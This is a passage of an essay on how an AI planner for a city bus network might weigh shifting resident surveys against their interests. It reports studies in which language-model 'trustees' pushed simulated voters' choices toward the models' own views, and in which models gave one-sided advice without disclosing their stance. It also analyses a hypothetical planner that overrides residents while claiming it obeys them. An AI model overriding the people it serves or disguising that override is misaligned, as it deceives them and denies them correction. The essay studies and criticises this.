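where t is the time since the vote and k sets how fast the weight builds up. If k were 0.1 a day, a vote would have about 10 per cent of its full weight after one day, half after a week and 95 per cent after 30 days. For a vote that stays the same, this is the running average in another form, with e^(−k) in place of 1 − a.

Members who switch to another proposal start again from zero, and *Hybrid-DAOs* warns that this may lead people to stick with a choice they no longer prefer. A city that wants residents to reconsider their views should not penalise them for doing so. The rule can also favour persistence over numbers. According to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026), a proposal passes once its accumulated support reaches a threshold, so a minority with steady interests can pass its proposal. With the same k, 300 residents who had backed a plan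 for 30 days would have a weight of 285, while 600 who had backed a rival plan since yesterday would have 57.

### The oil-spill panel's advice

Averaging surveys has an official precedent. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the American authorities wanted to put a price on damage to a coast that most of the public would never visit. To estimate it, researchers surveyed people on whether they would pay a stated sum to prevent another spill. Critics called the answers meaningless, so the government's ocean agency, NOAA, asked a panel of economists and survey experts to judge the method.

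In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded that contingent valuation surveys could, under certain conditions, be reliable enough to be the starting point for a court's assessment. One condition was to reduce noise by "averaging across independently drawn samples taken at different points in time". They added that a clear and substantial trend in the answers would cast doubt on the finding.

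They also advised against surveying too soon after an accident, when people might not believe that the coast would recover. Researchers who could not wait for the recovery might repeat the survey until the amount people offered settled down, "assuming that it does". A city that has just rebuilt its bus network could likewise give little weight to surveys from the first few weeks.

The advice about trends needs adapting for the bus planner. A court has to settle on one amount for one event, so if the answers keep rising, it may doubt that the surveys have measured anything fixed. But the planner wants to know what residents want now. If support for a network has gone from 50 to 55 to 60 per cent, the average of 55 describes an earlier public, so the planner should look at the latest figure, 60.

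In *Temporal Reliability of Estimates from Contingent Valuation*, Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995) tested whether the timing of interviews mattered by surveying two separate samples, more than two years apart, about a programme to protect the same Alaskan waters. The shares voting for and against the programme did not differ between the samples. In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003), Carson and several of the same researchers add that surveys in one part of Ohio gave statistically indistinguishable results at three points within a year.

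These results show that opinion on a costly public programme can hold steady for years, at least when everyone reads the same detailed description first. They are less useful as evidence for averaging, because averaging readings that agree only reduces the sampling error, and a designer mainly needs a rule for readings that differ.

Preferences have been less stable in other surveys of this type. *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay* reports an experiment in which the same people made the same set of choices online twice, a year apart. The estimated weights on the features of the options changed significantly. The amount people would pay for any single feature changed only slightly, at the edge of statistical significance, but these small changes could add up to significantly different values for whole policies. A designer who has learned weights from paired choices should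 therefore check whether the system's decisions would change, as well as whether each weight has changed.

### The cost when opinion really changes

Suppose support for the frequent network has been 40 per cent for years and then rises to 60 per cent for good. After n surveys at the new level, the average is

60 − 20 × (1 − a)^n.

With a = 0.3, the average is 46 per cent after the first survey and 50.2 after the second, so the city changes the network at the second survey. With a = 0.1, the average is still 49.4 per cent after the sixth survey and passes half at the seventh. At that setting, residents wait seven months for something three in five of them want if the surveys are monthly, or seven years if they are yearly, as Gallup's immigration polls are.

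The average takes longer to pass half when the majority is narrow. If support settles at 54 per cent instead of 60, the average passes half at the fourth survey with a = 0.3 and at the twelfth with a = 0.1. In the bus planner's case, where support drops from 54 to 44 per cent, a = 0.3 gives the same delay as a three-month average, and a = 0.1 gives the same delay as a twelve-month one.

Developers face the same choice when they train AI models on preferences collected over a long period. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes a training method that gives older comparisons less weight. It uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which scores can change over time, and a parameter γ between 0 and 1 controls how fast old comparisons lose weight. As γ approaches 1, all comparisons count equally, as in the ordinary model.

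Rosa, the invented judge of kidney patients, counted one child as much as 10 years of life in her last session. Weighting all three of her sessions equally gives 15 years, and weighting each session half as much as the next gives about 13. The second method stays closer to her latest view, but the designer still has to justify halving the weights.

Forgetting everything at the same rate wastes data if only some people have changed. *PEARL* (2026) presents a method for forgetting selectively. One of its tests simulated a public in which 75 per cent of users reversed their preferences over three rounds and then kept the new ones. Like its rivals, the method did badly during the change, but it recovered, and by the tenth round it was 3.6 points ahead of a method that always chose whatever currently looked best. The simulation was designed so that the new preferences would last. A real public's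 may not, and if opinion is in a cycle, a system that learns quickly may finish learning just as people change back.

### Bands, waiting periods and second votes

A band uses separate thresholds for acting and for undoing the action. The city might adopt the frequent network when support reaches 55 per cent and drop it only when support falls to 45 per cent. Between those levels, it keeps whichever network it has.

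Another option is a waiting period, in which the city acts only if two surveys in a row show a majority for change. The table compares these rules in three situations. In the last, the public is split exactly in half, so chance alone decides which side each survey of 1,000 people favours.

| Rule | Gallup's figures, 2023 to 2026 | Lasting rise from 40% to 60% | Evenly split public |
|---|---|---|---|
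| Defer to the latest survey | Acts, then reverses | Acts at the 1st survey | Switches about every 2nd survey |
| Average, a = 0.3 | Never acts | 2nd | About every 4th |
| Average, a = 0.1 | Never acts | 7th | About every 7th |
| Band, 55% and 45% | Acts, then reverses | 1st | Almost never |
| Two surveys in a row | Never acts | 2nd | About every 6th |
| Average, a = 0.3, with the band | Never acts | 4th | Almost never |

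Averaging alone does not stop a city from switching back and forth when residents are evenly divided. With a = 0.3 and monthly surveys, the city would still rebuild its network about three times a year for no reason. The band nearly eliminates these rebuilds, because if true support were 50 per cent, fewer than one in a thousand surveys of 1,000 people would show 55 per cent or more.

The band prevents reversals caused by small movements, but it doesn't prevent the reversal on immigration. Gallup's figure was 55 per cent in 2024, which reaches the upper threshold, and 30 per cent in 2025, which is far below the lower one.

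A band can also block a majority permanently. If support in the monthly survey drops to 44 per cent, the city abandons the frequent network, and if support then returns to 53 per cent and stays there, the city never brings it back. Averaging would have restored it after a delay. A city that uses a band should therefore add a time limit, such as holding a council vote whenever a majority inside the band has lasted a year.

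Nevada citizens can propose amendments to the state constitution, but these take effect only if voters approve them at two general elections in a row. Ballotpedia's *Voters in Nevada must approve Question 6, related to abortion* (2024) reports that 17 amendments had faced a second vote by 2024. Voters approved 13 of them again and rejected four. Support fell for 14 of the 17, and the average change was a drop of 8.7 points. Support fell most for a measure on energy regulation, from 72.4 per cent in 2016 to 33.0 per cent in 2018. Support for a proposal for ranked-choice voting and open primaries fell from 53 to 47 per cent.

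Two more amendments passed their second vote in November 2026, bringing the total to 15 out of 19. One protects access to abortion and won nearly two-thirds of the vote (WORLD, *Nevada voters cement abortion access into state constitution*, 2026). The other requires voters to show identification. It won 73 per cent in 2024 (Nevada News and Views, *Nevada Voters Ratify Question 7*, 2026) and just over 62 per cent in 2026 (Nevada News and Views, *Nevada Went Blue, and Still Backed Voter ID*, 2026).

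The falls in support may have causes other than Nevadans reconsidering their first vote. Only amendments that pass the first time get a second vote, and some of those passed because the campaign, turnout or mood happened to favour them. Support for these would tend to drop even if nobody had reconsidered. Opponents may also campaign harder once a measure is one vote from becoming law, and different people vote in presidential and midterm years.

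The rule kept the state from adopting an energy policy that two-thirds of voters rejected two years later, but it also delayed 15 other amendments by two years, even though voters approved them both times. It also favours existing law, because opponents can block a change by winning either vote. If the two results were independent, a proposal with an even chance at each election would pass both only a quarter of the time.

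Nevada's delay is easier to defend than one set by a designer, because voters chose it in 1962, by 56 per cent. But Florida's voters rejected a similar rule in 2020, and North Dakota's did so in 2020 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia. Before the planner starts work, a city could ask its residents whether they want it to follow each survey or wait for a second one.

### When policy changed between surveys

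Averaging answers over time is valid only if people answered the same question each time. When people express a relative preference, such as wanting fewer buses than they have now, the question changes whenever the policy does.

Suppose the city runs 60 buses a day on the main street and 70 per cent of residents want fewer. The system cuts the service to 45, and the share who want fewer drops to 30 per cent. If the latest answer gets a weight of a = 0.3, the average is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 70, or 58 per cent, so the system cuts the service again, to 35 buses. Now only 10 per cent want fewer, the average falls to 43.6 per cent, and the system stops. Seventy per cent of residents did not want the second cut, but the system made it because the average still included answers about the old 60-bus timetable.

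The simplest remedy is to restart the average each time the policy changes. The city would lose the use of its earlier surveys for a while. It would also have to define in advance what counts as a policy change, or officials could discard an average they dislike by altering one timetable. Where people can say how many buses they want, averaging that number is better.

The same problem makes it hard to say which rule did better on Gallup's figures. The average of 37.1 per cent for 2026 combines answers about very different levels of immigration. If public opinion works like a thermostat here, the fall to 30 per cent might never have happened under a system that left policy alone in 2024, and the next poll could have shown 55 per cent or more.

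The deferring system in the example also lacked good grounds for undoing its restriction, because the largest group in 2025 wanted immigration kept at its present level.

### Choosing by the cost of each mistake

A system that acts too soon may have to reverse its decision, and one that waits too long leaves people with something they no longer want. Let q be the chance that a change in opinion will last, D the cost of waiting to find out if it does, and S the cost of one switch. If the change is temporary, acting at once means paying for two switches, there and back. So acting at once is better when

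q × D > (1 − q) × 2S.

Suppose rebuilding the bus network would be as bad for residents as four months of living with a network they do not want, and the planner could learn most of what it needs by waiting two months. Then S is 4 and D is 2, and the planner should act at once only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the change in residents' wishes will last. For a small timetable change, where S is 0.25 and D is still 2, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Selling a depot is so hard to reverse that a single survey could hardly ever justify doing it at once.

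So no single value of a suits every decision, even for the same residents. The planner might follow the latest survey on the colour of the buses, use a = 0.3 with a band for the network, and let the council decide on the depot after two surveys a year apart.

The formula adds up the harm to everyone, which hides who bears it. Delay harms residents who want the new network, while reversal harms everyone who has rearranged a job or a school run around it, including people who never wanted it. Neither has much effect on a resident who drives everywhere, but that resident's survey answer counts as much as the answer of a cleaner who relies on the last bus. If the city cut that bus for two months and then restored it, the resident who drives might not notice, but the cleaner might have lost their job. The city should estimate the harm separately for groups like these before it sets the rule.

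An AI planner can sometimes also reduce the harm from misjudging public opinion. Steingrüber and Baum observe that people are not coerced if they can easily go elsewhere, and suggest keeping several AI systems available for this reason. A bus planner could similarly keep the old late service running, or provide a shared taxi at the same fare, for the first few months of a new network. A cleaner who relies on the late bus would then depend less on whether the planner had judged the change in opinion correctly.

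For decisions that the city cannot undo, the rule can make it harder to go ahead than to stop. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* describes how the online organisation Lido lets members vote only against a proposal, not for it, on the last day of voting, so that nobody can push one through at the last minute. The city could require two surveys with at least 55 per cent support before it offers the depot for sale. Until the council signs the contract, a single survey showing support below half could halt the sale.

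## Acting on people's interests instead of their stated wishes

Deferring and smoothing both rely on what residents say they want. The bus planner could instead keep the frequent network because patients miss fewer clinic appointments under it, even if a majority has opposed that network for a year. The planner would need an account of what is good for residents and a way to measure it.

### What counts as an interest

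On one account, people's interests are whatever they would want if informed and rational. Qizilbash (2021), in *Informed preference consequentialism, contractarianism and libertarian paternalism*, traces this idea to the philosopher John Stuart Mill and the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi asked what a person would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind that favoured rational choice.

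A system using this account would have to estimate an answer nobody has given. The bus planner could correct residents' factual mistakes and ask them again, or use the result of a deliberative poll. It could also have a language model predict what each resident would say with full information. The prediction would take little effort, but nobody could check it, because no resident will ever know everything and reason perfectly.

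Qizilbash explains that Harsanyi would have allowed governments to act on this account by coercing people only to prevent "utterly intolerable damage". The philosopher James Griffin, who influenced Harsanyi, counted deciding for oneself among the things that make a human life go well. If Griffin is right, a planner that correctly predicted what informed residents would want would still make their lives worse in one respect by taking the decision away from them.

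Other philosophers hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) draws on research that lists physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. The planner could measure some of these through missed appointments, falls on the way to the bus stop, and how often older residents visit their friends. But the list does not show how many missed appointments are as bad as one lost visit. Setting that weight is a value judgement, and Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system with such judgements hidden in it can become paternalistic. They want users and communities to choose the goals.

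The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as evidence of welfare. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, summarise the argument from his 2012 book. You usually know a good deal about what will benefit you, so your preferences are a useful guide to your welfare, even though getting what you want is not what makes your life go well. Your preferences are a worse guide when you have the facts wrong, when bias distorts your judgement, or when you are choosing for reasons other than your own benefit.

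On this account, the planner would keep the survey but also ask what residents know and why they answered as they did. A resident's answer about a bus they take every day would be strong evidence of their interest. If a car owner supports late buses to help hospital cleaners, the answer is almost no evidence about the car owner's own welfare. It may still deserve full weight in a public decision, since people can vote for what they think is right as well as for what suits them.

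All three accounts raise the question of when to measure. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers train chatbots on what pleases people at the end of a reply, and that they should also look at the following weeks, such as whether people regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. A city could likewise ask about regret six months after changing its buses. Measuring regret has the same weakness as the test of later approval in *Constructive Alignment*, because a system can influence what people come to regret.

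Residents may also be poor judges of whether a system has understood them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped personalise AI agents to represent them on home energy use. Some endorsed the agent's views as their own even though they and the agent had expressed them in clearly different ways. Many people have no settled view on home energy, and the same is probably true of bus networks.

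### Delegates, trustees and extrapolated volition

The politician Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee when he told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Burke thought a representative who gave up that judgement to follow voters' opinions betrayed them. James Madison, a founder of the American system of representation, conceded that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge.

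Bristol's voters could listen to Burke's reasons and choose someone else at the next election. Residents have the same protection from an AI trustee only if the city publishes the AI's reasons and lets residents replace it. One supplier's model might also advise hundreds of cities, so a single mistake about what is good for people could affect all of them.

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version of the informed-preference account, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would work out what humanity would collectively want if people knew more, thought faster and were more united, and act on it. Nobody knows how to carry out the calculation. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) adds the objection that such a system would deceive real people if it concluded that idealised people would approve of a well-meant deception.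 The paper proposes fixed requirements, including honesty, that no prediction about people's wishes could override.

### An experiment with simulated voters

In *From Delegates to Trustees* (October 2025), Fulay, Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when a language model votes as a trustee instead of a delegate. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on these people's behalf.

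The ballot had ten contested policies, on subjects such as abortion, the minimum wage and immigration, and five on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in drinking water and vaccination for schoolchildren. Each policy also had a reworded version for which a "yes" meant roughly the opposite. The researchers recorded each model's "default", which was how it voted when given no biography.

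As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good each outcome would be for the person, from 0 to 100, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. The researchers used two formulas. In one, the model gave a score for each of six five-year periods, and the total for an outcome was

U = u₀ + a·u₁ + a²·u₂ + a³·u₃ + a⁴·u₄ + a⁵·u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for the last five. Here a weight a close to 1 favours the long term, because distant years count almost as much as the present. Suppose a policy gives someone scores of 30, 40, 55, 65, 70 and 70, while rejecting it gives 50 in every period. With a = 1, the totals are 330 and 300, so the trustee votes yes. With a = 0.5, they are about 78 and 98, so it votes no.

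In the other formula, the model gave one short-term score and one long-term score, and

U = a·(short-term score) + (1 − a)·(long-term score).

Here, the closer the weight a is to 1, the more the short term counts. Claude scored universal healthcare for Maria, an imaginary Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Passing it scored 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, while rejecting it scored 75 and 50. The weighted totals are equal at a = 0.5. The trustee votes yes if a is lower, because the long term then counts for more, and no if a is higher. Claude predicted that Maria herself would vote no.

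The main results average the votes from both formulas. Because *a* runs in opposite directions in the two formulas, the researchers had to reverse one scale first to avoid mixing long-term votes with short-term ones. The paper does not describe this step.

When the trustee gave most weight to the long term, its votes on contested policies moved towards the model's own default.

| Votes that matched the model's default on contested policies | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
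|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

Averaged over the four models, support for increasing immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The defaults leaned liberal, so the trustee changed Republicans' votes far more than anyone else's. A city that used such a trustee would override some groups much more often than others.

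On the five consensus policies, the trustee's votes usually moved towards the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 to nearly 100 per cent, and Republicans' agreement with the experts rose from 68 to 87 per cent. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees decide better where experts agree but impose more of the model's opinions where experts disagree.

The design cannot show that the trustee decided better. On the consensus policies, the models' defaults already matched the experts in 39 of 40 cases (four models and ten wordings; the exception was on genetically modified food). A trustee that ignored the biographies and simply voted for its own default would also have moved towards the experts. Researchers would need to test policies on which a model's default differs from the experts' view. Whether the trustee's votes then moved towards the experts or towards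 the default would show whether it was using evidence about what benefits people or only repeating its own view.

Another of the paper's examples suggests that the vote could change even without long-term thinking. GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, a Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance, would oppose a state pension for everyone over 65. As a trustee, it scored the pension 85 for her in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it, so the pension scores higher at every value of a. The vote changed because the trustee considered only what would benefit Margaret and ignored what she thought the government should do. She had not misjudged her finances, so the trustee was not correcting a mistake.

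The trustees' votes also depended on wording. GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified food on behalf of every voter, but it also voted to ban it 97 per cent of the time when the proposal was worded as a ban. Claude Haiku voted to allow it 100 per cent of the time and to ban it 86 per cent of the time. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini was not capable enough to give reliable scores. A city would have to ask an AI trustee the same question in several fair wordings, as it would when asking residents.

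The simulated delegate was not a reliable baseline either. Its 59 per cent support for more immigration is close to the result of one real poll that left out the option of no change, but far above the result of another that included it. Since the voters were imaginary, nobody could ask them whether the delegate had predicted their votes correctly or the trustee had served them well. Delegates make many mistakes with real people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that models trained to predict which of two policies a person preferred were right 70 to 77 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

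### Newer models differ more from one another

Developers have since replaced all four models. Fulay and colleagues' experiment cost only about $500, so a city could afford to repeat it with the model it planned to use. Two studies from 2026 suggest the result would depend heavily on the model.

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, first made six models choose a side on 220 contested questions. Then, in fresh conversations, a user who leaned one way asked for help thinking the question through. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller open models, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B, mostly went along with the user. Grok 4.6 pushed its own view more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies, but for different reasons. When made to choose a side, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions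 and Claude on only 4 per cent.

All six models could argue either side at almost full strength when asked to, so the differences probably come from training rather than ability. The models' own views still affected the help they gave. Across all subjects, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46 per cent of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16 per cent when it had chosen the same side. These one-sided replies usually didn't mention that the model had a view. The study tested advice, and no model had to estimate anyone's long-term interests, so it does not show how these models would vote as trustees.

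Newer models do not all lean the same way either. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models cast their own votes on 48 Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 agreed with the public's decision on 97.9 per cent of them and Grok on 60.4 per cent. The referendum results are public, so GPT-5.4 may have memorised some of them. Grok voted yes only three times, and it rejected conservative proposals about as often as progressive ones. If it followed the same pattern when voting as a trustee, it would keep whatever bus network the city already had and say this served the residents' interests.

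### The trouble with correcting people's choices

A system might avoid imposing its own opinions by correcting only people's errors, acting on what residents would have chosen without lapses of attention, memory or self-control. Many behavioural economists have proposed something similar, but Infante and colleagues argue that this approach often assumes preferences that do not exist.

In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who had to choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told you own a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, so an economist who wants to correct the error has no correct value to aim for.

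To supply one, the economist has to assume that each student has a hidden preference that stays the same in every context. Infante and colleagues describe this as a picture of a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how attention and feelings produce people's choices, including their consistent ones, without assuming such an agent exists. The economists also haven't explained how the agent would reason its way to a complete set of preferences.

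The economists could reply that they only mean what a person would choose with perfect reasoning. Infante and colleagues answer with a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe, but also has Einstein's intelligence, a memory that holds all published information, and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake would be. These facts may not settle how much enjoyment is worth giving up for better health. If they do not, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, so better reasoning would not reveal what Joe "really" prefers.

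Some researchers have turned this kind of correction into a calculation. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments. If the answers are inconsistent, the doctor fits a model that includes the patient's tendencies to overweight losses and misjudge probabilities. The doctor then sets both tendencies to neutral and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

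An automated bus planner could treat part of a resident's stated preference as an error. Suppose a resident's answers imply that each minute added to the walk counts twice as much as each minute saved waiting, because the resident sees the longer walk as a loss. A network with more frequent buses would add three minutes of walking and save five of waiting. With the resident's own weights, the loss of 6 outweighs the gain of 5. If the planner removes the extra weight as an error, the loss is only 3, and the planner records that the resident really prefers the more frequent network. But the resident may care about keeping a stop close to home. The arithmetic is the same in either case, and the planner's designer chose to call the extra weight an error.

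Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. For example, when several companies sell identical energy at different prices, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can tell that they would rather pay less without a theory of hidden preferences, because the prices rank the options independently of anyone's judgement. There is no such ranking for cake and fruit, or for walking and waiting.

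### Replies from Hausman and Thoma

Hausman at first rejected this criticism, but accepts it in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) and drops the inner agent. Hausman still thinks that governments can sometimes tell when people choose badly. They can use general rules about what is good for most people, such as that overeating is harmful. In one example, Mary, who is close to being diabetic, eats two helpings of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. Hausman considers the second helping a mistake because eating that way is likely to harm her, not because her regret proves that the "real" Mary wanted to refuse.

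These rules are too crude to fit every individual. *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* (Hausman, 2018) gives the example of someone who has just lost his job and may need the comfort of chocolate cake more than he needs fruit. Hausman therefore uses the rules mainly to support mild measures that people can easily ignore, such as putting the fruit at the front of the counter, and considers the rules a questionable basis for coercion. This is a serious limit for the bus planner, because residents without cars cannot ignore the city's only bus network.

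Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, tries to judge people's interests by their own standards. Thoma locates those interests in people's underlying desires about features of the options, such as health, taste and cost. People combine these desires into a preference only when they have to choose, and they can make mistakes when they do. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who turns down a mince pie, not knowing that it is meat-free, has failed by their own standards to get what they wanted.

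Thoma defends a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and would otherwise have chosen differently. Unless someone can show both, the choice stands. When a person's choices vary with the context and none is a proven mistake, the method leaves open which option is better for them. Their desires may be too vague to settle the matter, or the observer may have too little evidence.

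By this test, the planner was wrong to count misinformed residents as half a person each, because many of them might have given the same answer with a correct map. The planner should show them all the map and ask again. Suppose 90 of the 300 who wanted many routes switch to the frequent network, and 10 of the 40 who wanted the frequent network switch to many routes. The frequent network, which had been losing by 560 to 440, then wins by 520 to 480. Halving the weights also made it the winner, but the new result consists of answers that residents gave. Hausman points out that informing people is not paternalistic, because they still make the judgement themselves.

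Thoma's method leaves many questions open, which would frustrate a designer who wants every option ranked. It also permits what Thoma calls means paternalism, or helping people towards their own goals by a route they did not choose. Thoma ends by doubting this, because if we respect people's mistaken judgements about what to aim for, it is not obvious why we should override their mistaken judgements about how to get there.

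### When to count an interest against a wish

Suppose tests find dangerous bacteria in a village's water supply. Seventy per cent of villagers believe the water is clean and want to keep it running. A system that manages the supply should shut it off, tell the villagers why and arrange clean water the same day.

Every account of interests supports this decision. Informed villagers would not want to drink the water, illness is bad for them whatever they want, and a preference based on a false belief is poor evidence of what will benefit them. In a similar example from Mill, someone is about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, Mill would let a passer-by seize the person and turn them back, since the person does not want to fall into the river. If there is time, Mill would usually have the passer-by warn the person and let them choose.

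A second laboratory can also repeat the test, and doctors can see whether cases of illness fall, so the system does not have to rely on a language model's opinion. Acting on a wrong result would deprive the villagers of their usual water for a few days, whereas ignoring a correct one could lead to deaths. An adult who knows the results and still wants to drink from the spring has a claim to make that choice for themselves. The public supply is different because it also reaches children and neighbours who want clean water.

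Immigration levels are a hard case because there is no single fact that most people have missed. More immigration might help a hospital that needs nurses, raise one tenant's rent and reunite another family. Someone who knew all of this would still have to decide how much each effect matters and, like SuperReasoner, might find that the facts do not settle the question. Many people also consider what is good for the country or fair to migrants, so a trustee that scores only each voter's personal benefit leaves out some of their main reasons.

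The trustee's answer would also be hard to check later. If a system raised immigration because it estimated that this would benefit 92 per cent of voters, and incomes had risen ten years later, people would still disagree about whether the change had been good for them. The models that produced that figure for Fulay and colleagues already leaned towards more immigration by default, and a model with a different default might have produced a different figure. A system should therefore not weigh its estimate of people's interests against their wishes on immigration. It can correct specific errors, for instance by telling people that border crossings have fallen, and then ask them again.

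The bus planner's clinic records fall between these cases. If the records are sound, patients miss fewer appointments under the frequent network, which most residents would agree is good. But residents could still disagree about how large that reduction must be to justify a longer walk for everyone else, and the records can't settle that. The planner should publish them before the next survey and give them to the council. If a majority still prefers many routes, the city could run a minibus to the clinic, which would protect the patients without overruling the other residents.

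## Detecting paternalism that is presented as obedience

Suppose a majority still prefers many routes after seeing the clinic records, but the planner keeps the frequent network because it estimates that residents will be better off with it. The city could announce that it has overruled residents for their own good, or that the planner has analysed the surveys and found that residents really want the frequent network.

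The second announcement is laundered paternalism, which means overriding people for their own good while presenting the result as what they really want. The bus service is the same in both cases. But after the first announcement, residents know who decided against them and why, and can vote the council out. After the second, the official record shows that they got what they asked for, and anyone who complains appears to be disagreeing with their neighbours.

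The deception can be unintentional. A designer may sincerely believe the adjusted figure is closer to what residents want, and several small adjustments that each look reasonable can together reverse a majority.

### Three practices that look similar

A city can depart from the majority's stated preference without laundering anything, as long as it describes what it has done.

| Practice | What the planner does | What the city tells residents |
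|---|---|---|
| Open paternalism | Keeps the frequent network against a majority, for the majority's own good | "Most of you opposed this, but we think it is better for you." |
| Protecting a minority | Keeps a midnight bus that most residents would cut | "Most of you would cut this bus, but some people have no other way home." |
| Correcting a measurement | Gives young residents' answers more weight because too few of them replied | "The survey reached too few young people, so we adjusted for that." |
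| Laundered paternalism | Keeps the frequent network against a majority, for the majority's own good | "Our analysis shows that this is the network you want." |

Open paternalism may still be wrong, but residents can argue with it. The city keeps the midnight bus for the cleaner who needs it, not for the good of the people it overrules, so keeping it is not paternalism. If the city falsely claimed that most residents wanted the bus, it would be deceiving them for the cleaner's sake.

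It is harder to distinguish correcting a measurement from presenting the planner's own judgment as the public's wishes. If a planner adjusts a survey because too few young people answered, it is making a claim about what the survey would have shown if more of them had, and a larger survey could prove that claim wrong. But if the planner treats every contrary answer as another mistake, no survey could disprove its claim about what residents "really" want.

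### Goodin's case for filtering preferences

The political philosopher Robert Goodin uses "laundering preferences" in a different sense, to mean filtering what goes into a collective decision, for reasons that officials can state and defend.

Goodin begins with the old objection that policies should not be judged by how well they satisfy people's wants, because some wants are vicious. The usual remedy is rights, which block certain decisions however many people favour them. Goodin calls this an output filter. He argues for input filters, which leave certain preferences out of the count.

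Suppose some commuters want to cut the midnight bus because they look down on night workers and don't want them on their street. A right to a late bus would save the service, but the city would still have counted contempt for night workers as a reason to cut it. Goodin thinks a government disrespects people just by counting such a wish, even if the wish never becomes policy.

He gives five grounds for leaving a preference out:

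- The person chose without important information or without thinking of all the options, so the choice is poor evidence of what they prefer.
- People have agreed, at least implicitly, to give up their meddlesome wishes if others do the same.
- The person wishes they did not have the preference, as when a smoker keeps trying to stop.
- The preference conflicts with something more central that the person also wants. Someone may refuse to wear a seat belt, for example, but have plans that depend on staying healthy.
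- Counting the preference would defeat the purpose of counting preferences. Following Harsanyi, Goodin takes that purpose to be sympathy for other people, which cannot require anyone to help a sadist.

People also filter their own preferences when they decide things together. Goodin cites observers of village meetings in Thailand, who found that villagers often voted differently on public works than they had said they would. They gave more weight to the good of the community as the meeting went on. He also notes that people vote for projects that will bring benefits only after their deaths, so a system should not assume that it has to consider the long term for them.

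Goodin accepts that officials who filter other people's preferences are being paternalistic, but he thinks two things make this less objectionable. The officials rely on people's actual preferences, not on a view of their interests that those people don't share, and they only disregard demands rather than force anyone to act. The second point matters little for bus passengers, because a planner that disregards enough residents' answers also decides which buses they can catch.

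The seat-belt case shows how filtering preferences can turn into paternalism presented as obedience. Goodin says the implied preference belongs to the driver whether or not the driver admits it. If a planner reasoned this way about buses, residents could not prove it wrong by disagreeing. Goodin hopes officials will later answer to a public that has come to approve of what they did, but a planner that also runs a persuasive assistant could help produce that approval.

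### Berlin's warning

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described how people have justified oppression by claiming to know what others really want. He distinguished negative freedom, which you have to the extent that other people don't interfere with you, from positive freedom, which is being your own master. People often speak of self-mastery as if each person had two selves, a rational one that ought to rule and an impulsive one that needs discipline. Someone who wants to control others can exploit this picture in four steps.

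1. I know better than you do what is good for you.
2. You would agree with me if you were as rational and well informed as I am.
3. Your real self therefore wants it already, whatever you say.
4. So I am not coercing you when I impose it, because you have chosen it.

Berlin accepts that the first two claims can be true. He thinks coercing people is sometimes justifiable if it serves a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were not ignorant of it or blind to it. He objects to the third claim, which he calls a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what someone would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

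The third claim matters because it removes the need for a justification. Someone who admits to coercing you owes you a reason, and that reason limits how far they may go. If you supposedly chose the treatment yourself, they need no reason, so the limit disappears. Your protests then seem to confirm that your real self is not in charge.

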